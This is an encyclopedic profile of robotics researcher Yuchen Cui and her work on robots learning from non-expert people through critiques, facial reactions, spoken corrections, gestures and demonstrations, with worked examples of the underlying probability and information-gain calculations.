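# Yuchen Cui: career and research in robot learning from people

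## Who is Yuchen Cui, and how did she come to UCLA?

Yuchen Cui is an assistant professor of computer science at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), where she directs the UCLA Robot Intelligence Lab. She studies robot learning, in which robots acquire skills from data rather than from instructions written by an engineer. In her work, the data comes mostly from people. A robot in a home or hospital will encounter tasks its makers never planned for, and the people available to teach it will usually be busy and know nothing about robotics. Nearly all of Cui's publications relate to how such people can teach robots with little effort.

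### Education and career

Cui received a bachelor's degree in computer engineering with Highest Distinction from Purdue University in 2015, according to *IC Spring Seminar Series with Guest Speaker Yuchen Cui*, Georgia Tech's notice for a talk in early 2024. That fall, she began a doctorate at the University of Texas at Austin under Scott Niekum. According to Niekum's curriculum vitae, he became an assistant professor there in August 2015 and supervised Cui from fall 2015 to fall 2021, so she was among his first students in Austin.

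Niekum wants personal robots to work in homes and workplaces with as little help from robotics experts as possible. One question he set for his group in Austin, the Personal Autonomous Robotics Lab, was how robots can learn from "heterogenous, noisy interactions" and still offer strong probabilistic guarantees of safety, according to UMass Amherst's page *Scott Niekum*. He moved to the University of Massachusetts Amherst in September 2022, a year after Cui finished, and now runs the Safe, Confident, and Aligned Learning + Robotics Lab there.

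The title of Cui's dissertation, *Efficient Algorithms for Low-Effort Human Teaching of Robots*, also describes her later research. Her papers from graduate school include work on robots learning from people's critiques of them and facial reactions to them. During that time she also interned at Honda Research Institute, Diligent Robotics (an Austin company that makes hospital robots) and Facebook AI Research. The Honda internship led to a 2019 paper on imitation learning. A paper she wrote with three Facebook researchers appeared in April 2022 and still listed her Texas affiliation.

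That same year she became a postdoctoral researcher in Dorsa Sadigh's ILIAD lab at Stanford University. Stanford ILIAD's *People* page lists her there from 2022 to 2024. Sadigh, an associate professor of computer science and electrical engineering, designs algorithms for autonomous systems that must interact safely and reliably with other agents, especially people. Several of Sadigh's earlier papers concern self-driving cars that plan around human drivers' reactions. Cui began working with Sadigh on robots that take instruction through language and gesture.

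In September 2023, while Cui was at Stanford, the university's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (Stanford HAI, 2023) named her one of its postdoctoral fellows for 2023/24, in a group of 30 scholars from fields including law and ecology. EECS Rising Stars, a workshop for young researchers in electrical engineering and computer science pursuing academic careers, also chose her for its 2023 cohort. Her UCLA appointment began on 1 July 2024. UCLA Samueli's *New Faculty Hires* lists her subject as machine learning through human-robot interaction and describes her appointment as part of an expansion that brought more than 30 new faculty members to the engineering school over about four years.

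### How a robot learns from a person

A robot arm that sorts a household's empty packaging into recycling and trash bins needs a *policy*, a rule that picks an action in each situation. Here the situation is what the camera shows plus the arm's current position, and an action is a small movement of the arm or gripper. Writing the policy by hand would be difficult because kitchens differ a great deal. Niekum, on his UMass Amherst page, calls writing code "an extraordinarily labor-intensive way" to give a machine human knowledge.

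The alternative is to show the robot what to do. A *demonstration* is a recorded example of a person doing the task or guiding the robot through it. The owner might move the arm by hand or with a controller, close the gripper on a water bottle, and release the bottle over the recycling bin. The robot stores this as a long list of pairs, each containing a situation and the action the person took in it.

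*Imitation learning* trains a policy to copy those actions. The simplest form adjusts the policy to make the recorded actions as probable as possible in the situations where the person took them. This is ordinary supervised learning, the same procedure that teaches a program to label photographs. Imitation learning is appealing because nobody has to specify the goal of the task.

Its well-known weakness is that the policy is trained only on situations the person happened to pass through. If the gripper closes a centimetre too far to the left, the bottle tips over and the camera shows something that is in none of the recordings. The next action is then close to a guess, and the arm drifts further from the recorded situations. In the paper from the Honda internship, Cui, Niekum and colleagues (2019) therefore want training data to include recoveries from bad states as well as successful runs.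 Someone who just wants the packaging sorted probably won't think to record a few recoveries, though a roboticist might.

Copying a movement also leaves out its purpose. If the household swaps the two bins, a policy that has learned to swing left with a bottle may keep swinging left and drop the bottle in the trash.

*Inverse reinforcement learning* is a way to infer the purpose behind a person's actions. The robot looks for a *reward function* that would explain why the person acted as they did. A reward function is a rule that scores situations or actions so that good behaviour gets a high total score. The robot can then work out a policy that scores well, by planning ahead or by trial and error. A robot that has inferred "one point for each bottle in the recycling bin" can cope with swapped bins, because the score depends on which bin the bottle ends up in, not on the direction of the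 swing.

### Why demonstrations leave the goal open

But many reward functions explain the same demonstrations. Suppose the owner gives three demonstrations, putting an empty water bottle and a rinsed soup can in the recycling and a greasy pizza box in the trash. Here are three rules the owner might have had in mind, and what each implies for two items the robot hasn't encountered before.

| Item | Recycle what is clean | Recycle plastic and metal | Recycle round containers |
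|---|---|---|---|
| Water bottle (demonstrated) | recycling | recycling | recycling |
| Rinsed soup can (demonstrated) | recycling | recycling | recycling |
| Greasy pizza box (demonstrated) | trash | trash | trash |
| Clean cereal box | recycling | trash | trash |
| Clean, flat plastic tray | recycling | recycling | trash |

All three rules fit the demonstrations perfectly, and they part ways on the first cereal box.

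A little probability makes the point exact. A common version of inverse reinforcement learning assumes that people mostly choose what scores well and sometimes slip. If R is a candidate reward function, the probability that the person chooses an option is

P(option | R) = exp(R(option)) / (sum of exp(R(alternative)) over all the alternatives, the chosen one included).

The robot then uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of each candidate. It multiplies the candidate's prior probability by the probability that candidate gives to all the recorded choices, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. If each rule in the table awards one point for the right bin and none for the wrong one, the chance that the owner picks the right bin is e/(e + 1), about 0.73, and the chance of all three recorded choices is about 0.39. That chance is the same under all three rules, so if the robot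 began by giving each rule a probability of one third, it ends with one third for each. Thirty more bottles and cans would still leave each probability at one third.

Sillier reward functions also remain possible. One that gives zero points to everything makes all behaviour equally good, including the owner's. The assumption of occasional slips counts against this one, because sorting at random would produce the three recorded choices only one time in eight. But it can't separate the three sensible rules from each other.

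A robot that guesses wrong in a kitchen might throw away a cereal box. Bıyık (2021), then a doctoral student in Sadigh's lab, gives a more serious example from driving. A car learns from a person's demonstrations, later meets an aggressive driver unlike any in those demonstrations, and causes an accident by doing what they would suggest. The person never wanted this, but nothing in the demonstrations ruled it out.

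### What more teaching costs

More demonstrations, with more kinds of packaging, could help, but Cui and Niekum argue in *Active Reward Learning from Critiques* that inverse reinforcement learning can need a prohibitive number of them to capture the subtleties of a task. For each one, the owner has to find a suitable item, guide an arm with six or seven joints through the motion, and put everything back. Arms with many joints are also awkward to steer, so the recordings include many detours and fumbles that people didn't mean to teach.

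Other ways of stating a goal can run into the same problem. One common method gives the robot a photograph of the finished result, taken in the robot's own surroundings. Someone often has to do the task before taking that photograph, and Cui, Niekum and colleagues (2022) point out in *Can Foundation Models Perform Zero-Shot Task Specification For Robot Manipulation?* that this defeats the purpose of having the robot.

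A cheaper way is to choose the examples better. In *active learning* the robot picks what to ask, so that each answer tells it as much as possible. Cui, Koppol and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Relationship between Interactions and Outcomes in Human-in-the-Loop Machine Learning*, a survey of the ways people can teach machines, measure the value of a question by its *information gain*:

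information gain = uncertainty before the question − expected uncertainty after the answer.

Uncertainty here is entropy, measured in bits; a fair coin toss has one bit. With three equally likely sorting rules, the robot starts with about 1.58 bits of uncertainty. If the owner never makes mistakes, asking about another water bottle, or even thirty more, gains nothing, because bottles go in the same place under all three rules. Asking about the cereal box gains about 0.92 bits on average. The answer "recycling" identifies the rule, while "trash" leaves two possible rules, which the robot can distinguish by asking about the plastic tray. The robot therefore needs at most two one-word answers to identify the rule.

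The arithmetic makes the method look somewhat better than it is, because the owner's real rule may not be among the three candidates. If the household follows a city ordinance about which plastics the local plant accepts, the robot will still narrow its list to a single, wrong rule after two questions.

Effort is also harder to count than the example suggests. The survey distinguishes four types of teaching and illustrates them with a warehouse robot that restocks shelves. A person can *show* the robot what to do, which is a demonstration. They can *categorize* what it did, for instance with one rating for the whole attempt, or *sort* several options from best to worst. Or they can *evaluate* the behaviour in detail, either by correcting it or by a *critique*, which marks parts of it as good or bad. A single good-or-bad rating takes much less work than a demonstration, but it carries at most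 one bit of information, so a robot that relies on such ratings may need a great many of them. Some questions that look easy also have no useful answer. If the robot asks which of two equally bad grasps is better, the teacher can't convey how it should hold the object. Cui and her co-authors treat the teacher's workload and the quality of the data as linked because the type of question affects both how well people teach and what the robot can learn from a reply.

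### Her aims as she stated them in 2023

Cui (2023), in *Interactive Robot Learning from Non-Expert Teachers*, her research statement for EECS Rising Stars, drew these strands into one programme. Her core objective was to build agents that adapt efficiently to new environments and tasks by interacting with teachers who are not experts. Training on large collections of existing data, followed by fine-tuning with human guidance, had shown great promise in machine learning, but she argued that this approach does not transfer easily to robots, because the training data is too unlike the tasks a robot ends up doing and experts are not always available to guide the fine-tuning. In her abstract for Georgia Tech in early 2024, she wrote that the general-purpose robot policies of the time succeeded on only 50 to 80 per cent of new tasks without further training, and that after deployment most robots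 would have only non-experts to learn from.

In the 2023 statement, Cui described two kinds of teacher whom the prevailing methods served badly. One is inattentive and gives sparse, often mistaken feedback. The other is expressive and mixes speech with facial expressions and gestures that a standard learning algorithm cannot use. Cui also wrote that a robot should need only limited teaching from either, because one that needs a lot no longer makes its owner's life easier.

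She proposed that robots use active learning to seek out informative data, and otherwise learn as much as they can from what people do anyway. That includes *implicit human feedback*, reactions such as facial expressions that people give without meaning to teach. When a robot asks a question, it knows what the answer refers to, but it has to interrupt someone. Implicit feedback takes no effort from the person but is more ambiguous, since a frown could be about the pizza box, the noise of the motor or something on the phone.

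## What did she work on during her PhD at UT Austin?

Cui's two main papers from Austin take opposite approaches to reducing the effort of teaching a robot. In the 2018 paper, the robot interrupts a person with carefully chosen questions, while in the 2020 paper it watches the person's face and asks no questions.

### Learning from critiques

Earlier active-learning methods for inferring a reward function often had the robot pick a situation it was unsure about and ask a person for the best action. In *Active Reward Learning from Critiques*, Cui and Niekum argued that people find this unnatural because they aren't used to choosing the best action in a single situation without context. Their algorithm, ARC, instead shows the person a short run of behaviour, and the person marks where it turns from good to bad or back. The person doesn't need to know how to operate the robot or be in the same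 room. Cui and Niekum imagined a robot contacting a remote call centre when it runs into an error.

Each round of ARC has four steps.

1. The robot draws a sample of reward functions that fit what it has learned so far. It starts from a random one, changes it slightly, works out the best policy under the new version, and is more likely to keep the change if it explains the person's labels better.
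2. It follows the best policy under each of several sampled reward functions to produce candidate runs, or trajectories. It shows the person the one with the highest expected information gain.
3. The person cuts the trajectory into segments and labels each one good or bad.
4. The robot treats every action in a good segment as a positive example and every action in a bad one as a negative example, updates its belief, and starts again.

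For the update, the robot needs the probability of each label under a given reward function R. Let Q(s, a) be the total reward it can expect if it takes action a in situation s and acts as well as possible afterwards, with later rewards counting slightly less. Then

P(good | R) = exp(αQ(s, a)) / (sum of exp(αQ(s, b)) over all available actions b)

P(bad | R) = 1 − P(good | R).

The number α sets how much weight the robot gives the labels. The robot multiplies these probabilities together for all the labelled actions and applies Bayes' rule, as in the recycling example.

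Suppose a robot on a grid can move in four directions and α is 1. Under one reward function, moving up has a Q of 2 and the other moves have a Q of 0. Under another, all four moves are equally good. The label "good" for moving up has a probability of 0.71 under the first and 0.25 under the second, so it favours the first by almost three to one. The label "bad" for moving left has probabilities of 0.90 and 0.75, so it is only weak evidence for the first. A "good" label usually teaches the robot more than a "bad" one, because most situations offer more wrong moves than right ones. The formula also handles ties awkwardly, because if two moves are equally good, neither can get a probability above one half, although a careful teacher would label both good.

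To estimate a trajectory's information gain, the robot calculates how far its belief would shift if the person called an action good, and how far if the person called it bad. It weights each shift by the probability it assigns to that answer, since a surprising answer would shift its belief a lot but is unlikely. For later actions, it has to assume it predicted the earlier labels correctly, so each step counts 10 per cent less than the one before.

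Cui and Niekum illustrated the calculation with questions about single actions on a 5×5 grid, where each cell had one of five features that determined its reward. After two initial demonstrations, the policy loss, which measures how far the robot's behaviour falls short of the best possible, was 60 per cent. Over four questions it fell to 32, 28, 24 and finally 0 per cent. These are all multiples of 4 per cent, or one cell in 25, so they probably count the cells where the robot would make a wrong move, from 15 at the start to none at the end. The entropy of the robot's belief about the reward function barely changed in the last round, from 151.7 to 150.4, so a robot can act perfectly while still being quite unsure what the person wants.

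For the main experiment, they ran ARC on 100 random 8×8 grids at each of four levels of complexity, from 8 features to 48. A program with access to the true rewards served as the teacher. They compared ARC with random trajectories and with active sampling, an older method by Manuel Lopes and colleagues in which the teacher gives the correct action wherever the robot's choice of action is most uncertain. In each round, the teacher gave up to eight correct actions for active sampling, and good-or-bad labels for a trajectory of up to eight actions for ARC.

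Active sampling learned faster per round at first. After 12 rounds, ARC had nearly caught up, and it was ahead on grids with few features. ARC did best of the three per label on the 48-feature grids, because a trajectory of eight actions needed only about two cuts.

The comparison by label treats one cut as the same amount of work as one demonstrated action, but the person also has to watch all eight moves and judge each of them. Cui and Niekum didn't measure that effort because they used a simulated teacher, which also made no mistakes in these comparisons. They tested ARC separately with up to 40 per cent wrong labels, and found that a lower α helped when the labels were that noisy. They planned a study with human teachers, but ARC was also very slow. For every action in every candidate trajectory, it ran two long sampling processes, and had to solve a whole planning problem at each step.

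### Asking where a mistake would cost most

*Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown, Cui and Niekum, 2018) addressed both the slowness and the gap between uncertainty and behaviour. Daniel Brown and Cui contributed equally to the paper, which appeared at the Conference on Robot Learning. For each sampled reward function, their algorithm calculates the loss from a given starting point, meaning how much worse the robot's current policy would do than the ideal one. It then takes a near-worst case for each starting point, such as the loss that 95 per cent of the samples stay below. The robot asks about the starting point where this near-worst loss is largest, and can stop asking once the loss is low enough everywhere, say within 5 per cent of the best achievable score. The algorithm took 0.01 seconds to generate a critique question on an 8×8 grid, against 866 seconds for ARC,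 though ARC learned more from each question. As with the recycling rules, the estimate can mislead if the owner's real goal isn't among the robot's candidates.

Cui's UCLA lab lists three other papers from her years in Austin. In 2019 she, David Isele, Kikuo Fujimura and Niekum used uncertainty to guide further data collection for imitation learning. She wrote the 2021 survey of human-in-the-loop learning with Pallavi Koppol, Henny Admoni, Niekum, Reid Simmons, Aaron Steinfeld and Tesca Fitzgerald. In 2022 she, Niekum, Abhinav Gupta, Vikash Kumar and Aravind Rajeswaran explored whether foundation models, large models trained on broad data and reused for many tasks, could make it easier for people to tell a robot its goal.

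### Learning from faces

All of this work still requires a person to do something for the robot. In *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2020), Cui and colleagues tried to use reactions that people have anyway. Cui and Qiping Zhang were joint first authors, and their co-authors were Alessandro Allievi, Peter Stone, Niekum and W. Bradley Knox. Knox and Stone had earlier developed TAMER, a method for training an agent with button clicks.

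Faces are much harder to interpret than clicks. A smile can mean satisfaction or frustration, and a reaction may come before the event it concerns or a few seconds after. EMPATHIC therefore learns what reactions mean from examples. First, people watch an agent do a task whose rewards the researchers know, and a neural network learns to predict those rewards from recordings of the viewers. Then people watch an agent whose rewards are unknown, and the network estimates the rewards from their reactions. The network's only input is the recordings of viewers, so researchers can try it on a different task.

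The training task was Robotaxi, a simple game in which a yellow bus drives around an 8×8 grid. It earns 6 points for picking up a passenger, loses 1 for hitting a roadblock and loses 5 for hitting a parked car. To provoke reactions, the researchers had the bus switch at random between three plans, two of which steered it into roadblocks or parked cars.

The researchers also gave the observers a financial stake. Each of the 17 observers, mostly computer science students, started with $12 in poker chips and paid $4 to lease a vehicle for each of three sessions. Every point was worth a dollar, and at the end they exchanged their chips for a gift card. They could choose their vehicle but didn't know that the choice affected only its appearance. The researchers told them that their reactions were "being recorded for research purposes" and said nothing about teaching.

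Before relying on a network, the six authors tried to read the faces themselves. Each watched one recorded session from every observer alongside a disguised version of the game, and ranked the three kinds of object from most to least rewarding. They scored the rankings with Kendall's τ:

τ = (pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) / all pairs.

Three objects make three pairs, so a perfect ranking scores 1, a ranking with one pair reversed scores 1/3, and a completely reversed ranking scores −1. Random guessing averages 0. Five of the six authors averaged above 0, but only one, who averaged 0.57, beat chance by a statistically significant margin. The average for all six was 0.21.

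Two of the researchers also labelled the observers' gestures without seeing the game. Frowns tended to follow bad events and nods tended to follow good ones, typically after about a second and a half. Smiles were common but didn't clearly go with either, although several earlier studies had treated them as approval. Reactions to losing one point looked much like reactions to losing five.

The network received facial movements and head motion extracted by the program OpenFace, and combined its predictions over a session to find the most probable ranking. It did significantly better than guessing on sessions held out from training (p = 0.0024, meaning guessing would do this well about once in 400 tries), though it had trained on other sessions with the same 17 people.

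A live test used ten new observers. As the bus drove, it updated its estimate of the ranking from their reactions and followed the best policy for the most likely ranking. It scored better than a random policy in 9 of the 10 sessions. In an appendix, Cui and colleagues instead report that nine sessions had a positive score, eight of them significantly above random. Because of the pandemic, they had to run the test at home with unpaid friends, who hadn't played the game first. They suspected that these conditions made the results worse.

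For the last test, 14 of the original observers watched a robot arm that earned 2 points for putting a can in a recycling bin and lost 1 for any other object. A slightly modified version of the Robotaxi network scored how positive their reactions were, and the researchers averaged the scores for each of eight prepared runs over everyone who had watched it. Ranking the runs by these averages agreed well with ranking them by the points the arm earned (τ = 0.70, p = 0.034). This is the most promising result in the paper, because the network had never trained on reactions to a robot arm. But it had trained on these people's faces, and the researchers didn't test it on new people and a new task together. A household robot would also rarely have a dozen viewers to average over.

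They acknowledged that their observers had only to watch, whereas people at home would be busy with other things. Their model also left out changes in what a viewer expects. For example, someone who has seen the bus hit five parked cars may no longer react to the sixth. They suggested adding gestures and gaze, which Cui later used at UCLA.

### How someone could misuse it

Cui and colleagues described three risks specific to EMPATHIC. One is that biased data may cause the network to misread people unlike those it trained on, which is a concern because most of the observers were students with an average age of 20. They warned against treating the network's output as a description of a person's character.

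Another risk is that a company or campaign could record people's reactions to advertisements or political messages without their consent, infer their views on sensitive subjects, and use the results to persuade them. This risk is hard to separate from the method's main attraction. The experiment relied on people who had agreed to be filmed but didn't know their reactions would train a machine, and the researchers debriefed them afterwards. Owners of a commercial robot would have to know from the start, and might then act for the camera.

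The third risk is that someone who knows a robot adapts to faces could fake reactions to manipulate it. Cui and colleagues gave the example of a hospital robot that is supposed to move through busy corridors without getting in the way, and whose manipulation by one person could harm others.

### Later work on implicit feedback

Researchers have since studied people who are busy with tasks of their own. Candon's (2026) Yale dissertation, *Robot Learning During Collaborations with Non-Expert Robot Users*, describes an online experiment, first published in 2023, in which 194 people played Space Invaders with a computer-controlled partner while their webcams recorded them. The partner came to help either early or late, and Candon trained models to predict which the player preferred. Survey answers contributed the most to the predictions. The best model based on them alone scored 0.52 on a scale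 where 1 is perfect and informed guessing gets about 0.33. Adding facial and head movements raised the best score to 0.56, and adding information about the game raised it to 0.60.

Facial expressions may also become less useful over time. When 72 people played six games with a small humanoid robot, Candon found that their expressions were weaker in the last two games than in the middle two. The robot's strategy had also changed, so boredom isn't the only possible explanation. But 40 people who posed for a robot photographer also became slightly less expressive. A robot that interpreted a blank face as indifference could learn less and less from its owner.

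Brain signals might avoid this problem. In *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control*, Kim (2025) used the electrical response that people's brains produce when they notice an error. A simulated robot arm received more reward when the signal suggested an error was less likely, and it learned about as well as with detailed handwritten rewards. However, Kim replayed recordings of 12 people who had watched a robot in an earlier experiment, so nobody was reacting to the arm that was learning. People would also have to wear an electrode cap, which is a lot to ask for a task like sorting packaging.

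In *I'm Not Mad, Just Focused* (2026), a robot used a vision-language model, which interprets images and text, to judge its partner's emotions and adapt to them. Of 40 participants, 31 preferred this version. But when the robot failed, their trust fell whether or not it adapted, with no significant difference between the two versions. Chatbot developers face the same ambiguity in text. *WildReward* (2026) describes reward models trained on how users respond in conversation, and its labelling rules treat a message such as "Okay, next question" as unclear unless the quality of the chatbot's answer makes the meaning clear.

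Candon's most recent method, developed with Zhang and others, uses people's actions to infer their preferences. If someone making a pizza always adds the sauce before the cheese, the robot can infer that it should pass the sauce first. In simulations, combining such actions with button presses reduced the error in the robot's estimate of people's preferences to 0.15, compared with about 0.25 for either source alone. In a test with 21 people, the combination again had the lowest average error, but the difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.07). With the combination, the robot would also have chosen wrongly 36 per cent of the time, slightly more than the 33 per cent with actions alone.

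## What did she add as a postdoc at Stanford?

In Cui's doctoral work, a robot could learn from critiques and facial reactions that it had done something wrong, but not what to do instead. At Stanford she worked on instructions that people give in words and gestures. With Sadigh's group, she also returned to demonstrations and studied why some produce much better policies than others.

### Correcting a robot while it moves

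Some people with limited mobility control a robot arm with a joystick on their wheelchair. The joystick has two axes, but the gripper can move in three directions and rotate in three ways. The simplest solution is switching between modes that each control two of the six movements, but users find this imprecise and mentally tiring.

An earlier system from the same group, LILA, learned from demonstrations what the joystick should do. After the user said "pick up the book and insert it into the bookshelf", pushing down might bring the gripper to the book. This is a form of *shared autonomy*, in which a person and a program share control of one robot. But LILA took only one instruction per task, so the user could get stuck if the book reached the shelf at a slight tilt.

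Cui and Siddharth Karamcheti jointly led the work on its successor, LILAC, which lets the user change what the joystick does by speaking. Cui, Karamcheti and colleagues (2023), in *No, to the Right*, turn the joystick's position into a movement with one multiplication:

movement of the gripper = B × position of the joystick.

The joystick's position has two numbers and the arm's movement has six, so B is a grid with six rows and two columns. Each column gives the effect of one joystick axis. A small neural network recalculates B as the arm moves, using the user's latest words and the positions of the arm and the objects.

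Suppose one column contains 0.6 for forwards, 0.8 for downwards and zeros elsewhere. Pushing the joystick along that column's axis moves the gripper diagonally down towards the book. When the user says "tilt down a little bit", the network produces a new B, and the same push now changes only the gripper's angle. Once the book is straight, the user presses a button to cancel the correction, and the joystick works as before.

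The researchers guided the arm by hand to record the demonstrations, so the recordings contain no joystick positions. During training, the network therefore had to compress the six numbers describing each movement into two, then rebuild the six as accurately as possible. This pushes it to reserve the two joystick axes for the movements the task needs at that point.

Corrections also differ in how much they depend on the surroundings. "To the left" means the same thing wherever the objects are, but "towards the blue marker" doesn't. The researchers had the language model GPT-3 sort phrases into these two groups, and the network ignored the surroundings for phrases like "to the left", so one recorded example of that phrase was enough. For five tasks, they needed 50 full demonstrations and less than two hours of recording corrections.

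They tested LILAC with 12 university students, only four of whom had operated a robot remotely before. Each student did three of the five tasks, twice with each of three systems: LILAC, LILA, and an imitation-learning policy that carried out the instruction by itself. The tasks included opening a drawer by a small knob, shelving a book with a few millimetres to spare, and "watering" a plant with marbles.

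LILAC had the highest success rate at every stage, from reaching the object to finishing the task, and its lead was statistically significant for every stage after reaching. The students also rated it significantly higher on six of seven survey questions. In one example from the plant task, the imitation policy knocked over the cup, while LILA reached the cup but couldn't grasp it. With LILAC, the user finished the task after two quick corrections.

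The imitation policy was a weak baseline, since it had about ten demonstrations per task when robots working alone typically needed thousands. LILA is the fairer comparison because its users also had a joystick. But some students did most of the task through corrections, moving one axis at a time, which is close to the mode switching that this approach was meant to replace. LILAC also interpreted each phrase in isolation, so it couldn't handle "no, the other way". When people said "rotate", some meant from their own point of view and others from the robot's.

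In later systems, the robot does more of the work. In *From Perception to Assistance* (2026), the operator steers an arm with hand movements in front of a camera while the program guides the gripper towards an object named in words. The operator then gives a hand signal for the robot to finish the task itself, such as turning an industrial valve.

### Pointing instead of describing

It is hard to specify in words one drawer among 64, or a tool whose name the speaker doesn't know. In *Gesture-Informed Robot Assistance via Foundation Models*, Lin, Cui and colleagues (2023) combined speech with gestures in a system called GIRAF. Other programs converted the speech and the gesture into text, and from that text alone a language model, GPT-3.5, wrote a short program for the robot. To work out what someone was pointing at, the short program extended a line from the index finger and, among the objects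 that fitted the words, chose the one nearest the line. If the person said "give me that tool", it would ignore a cup even if the cup was closer to the line.

Eleven people asked a robot to open drawers and fetch tools, with up to three attempts per object. GIRAF's success rate was more than 70 per cent higher than a words-only system's. Before picking anything up, the robot moved its gripper to the object and asked whether it was the right one. This slowed the exchange, but Lin and colleagues considered it important for safety because they couldn't fully control what the model wrote.

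They also wrote 36 scenarios with other gestures, such as a hammering motion with the words "give me the tool that does this". GIRAF produced the right plan in 81 per cent of them, but people had already done much of the interpretation by labelling the gestures with words such as "hammering". When the researchers replaced the labels with descriptions of the hand's shape and movement, GIRAF solved about half of the scenarios with mimed actions and none of those with conventional signs such as a thumbs-up.

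Newer robots often use vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and instructions directly into movements. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *GIVE* that these models still overlooked gestures. To fix this, they draw the person's hand skeleton and a line from the fingertip onto the robot's camera image, and add a written description of the gesture.

### Remembering corrections

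LILAC does not retain corrections, so a user who says "tilt down" today will have to say it again tomorrow. *Distilling and Retrieving Generalizable Knowledge for Robot Manipulation via Language Corrections* (Zha, Cui and colleagues, 2023) presents DROC, a system that keeps what it learns from corrections. Lihan Zha led the work, which appeared at a robotics conference in 2024.

Suppose someone asks the robot to put the scissors in the top drawer, and it reaches for them while the drawer is still shut. The person says, "You should open the drawer first." GPT-4 classifies this as a mistake in the plan and writes a new one. If the gripper then misses the handle and the person says, "move a little bit to the right", GPT-4 classifies that as a mistake in the movement and adjusts it. Afterwards, GPT-4 summarises what might be useful again, such as the robot's limit of holding one thing at a time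 or the grasp that worked on this handle.

For a new task, GPT-4 first selects stored tasks with a similar description. The system then compares images of the objects, because two drawers may need different grasps if one has a knob and the other a horizontal handle.

In the first round of each task, DROC needed fewer than half as many corrections as an earlier system that treated every correction as a new instruction. After two rounds it needed few or none. In tests of planning on new tasks, it averaged between 0 and 0.67 corrections, depending on the type of knowledge, compared with 1 to 1.5 for a version that just reused old plans.

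Three of the authors gave the corrections in the tests of movement, so those results measure how well the system remembers but not how easily a newcomer can teach it. Stored facts can also go out of date. In one test, the robot has to remember that the white shelf is full, which stops being true once someone removes a book.

### What makes a demonstration good?

Researchers often tried to improve imitation learning by recording a wider range of situations. Cui's 2019 paper, with its emphasis on recoveries from bad states, belongs to that tradition. Belkhale, Cui and Sadigh (2023), in *Data Quality in Imitation Learning*, argued that variety can also do harm. They defined quality by what happens after training:

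quality = −(difference between the situations the trained policy gets into and those the demonstrator gets into).

The best possible score is zero. Quality under this definition depends on the learning algorithm as well as the demonstrations, so the same demonstrations can be good for one algorithm and bad for another. Quality also can't be calculated before training, so they looked for properties of the data that affect it.

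One is *action divergence*, the gap between what the policy does and what the demonstrator would do in the same situation. They proved that, for a task with H steps numbered from 0,

difference in situations ≤ (1/H) × sum over all steps t of (H − t) × action divergence at step t.

In a 100-step task, a mismatch at the first step counts 100 times as much as one at the last, because the robot can drift for the rest of the task.

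Inconsistent demonstrators increase action divergence. Suppose a glass stands between the gripper and a bottle. One person steers 5 centimetres to the left of the glass and another 5 centimetres to the right. A simple policy that outputs one movement and minimises its average squared error will learn to go straight ahead and hit the glass, which nobody demonstrated. Going straight gives an error of 25 for each demonstration, while going left or right gives 0 for one and 100 for the other, an average of 50. More flexible policies can represent both routes, but Belkhale and colleagues pointed out that even these struggle if each situation appears only a few times in the data.

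The other property is *transition diversity*, or how much the result of the same action varies, for instance because a motor is imprecise. This variation can help because the demonstrator ends up in unplanned situations and shows how to continue from them. But when there are too few recordings, it leaves too little data on each situation.

To separate the two effects, they generated demonstrations with programs and added random noise either to the demonstrator's actions or to the results of those actions. They chose the amounts so that both kinds of noise produced equally varied situations. In a simple obstacle-avoidance task with ten demonstrations, policies succeeded 88 to 100 per cent of the time with noisy results, compared with 78 to 89 per cent with noisy actions. When they combined noisy actions with a fixed amount of noise in the results, policies succeeded at least 93 per cent of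 the time.

In a harder task, where a simulated arm put a square nut on a peg, adding noise to the results in the training data helped only up to a point. With 200 demonstrations and a fixed amount of noise during testing, the success rate rose from 27 to 82 per cent as they added noise to the training data, then fell to 48 per cent as they added more.

They also examined existing recordings of people doing the nut task. Action variance here measures how much people's actions differ in similar situations.

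| Demonstrators | Demonstrations | Policy's success rate | Typical length in steps | Action variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proficient | 200 | 58% | 150 | 0.073 |
| Better | 100 | 36% | 190 | 0.062 |
| Okay | 100 | 12% | 250 | 0.099 |
| Worse | 100 | 2% | 350 | 0.061 |

Shorter demonstrations were associated with better policies, although the proficient group also supplied twice as many demonstrations. Action variance was a poor indicator of quality, since the worst group had the lowest variance. People in that group grasped different parts of the nut, and Belkhale and colleagues suspected that measuring variance at single steps misses such differences. Cui's UCLA lab has since studied the problem using measures based on smoothness.

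### Getting more from fewer recordings

Three other papers from Sadigh's group addressed the shortage of good demonstrations. *HYDRA* (Belkhale, Cui and Sadigh, 2023) had the robot move straight to waypoints in open space and switch to fine movements near objects. This made the training data more consistent and raised success at making coffee to 80 per cent, four times that of the best alternative. *FlowRetrieval* (Lin, Cui and colleagues, 2024) supplemented a few new demonstrations with old recordings of similar motions, so that recordings of turning a tap could help a robot learn to turn a doorknob. *Masked Imitation Learning* (Hao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) taught a policy which sensors to ignore, such as a colour camera whose images change from one kitchen to the next.

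Others have since refined the search for useful old recordings. *COLLAGE* (Kumar, Dass and colleagues, 2025) combines several kinds of similarity, giving more weight to those whose selected recordings best predict the actions in the new demonstrations. In tests on real robots, this improved success by 57 per cent over the best alternative.

Cui was also one of many co-authors on *Open X-Embodiment* (2023), a collaboration among 21 institutions that pooled more than a million recordings from 22 types of robot.

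### How to record a demonstration

Most large robot datasets come from *teleoperation*, in which a person controls the robot through a device. *How to Train Your Robots?* (Li, Cui and Sadigh, 2025), which appeared after Cui had moved to UCLA, compared guiding the arm by hand with using two such devices, a virtual-reality controller that the arm follows and a spacemouse, a kind of joystick for three-dimensional movement. One person recorded 100 demonstrations of each of three tasks with each method, and the researchers tested every resulting policy 20 times.

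Hand guidance produced the best policies for opening a drawer and turning over a glass. It did badly at pressing a sanitiser pump because it records the arm's positions but not how hard the person pushed. When the robot replayed those positions to work out its own commands, it failed to press the pump on the first try, and the correction needed to make it work produced jerky data.

Twelve students, half of them experienced in training robots, also tried all three methods. They needed less practice with hand guidance and found it less frustrating, but more physically demanding. Most said they would choose teleoperation to collect a large dataset.

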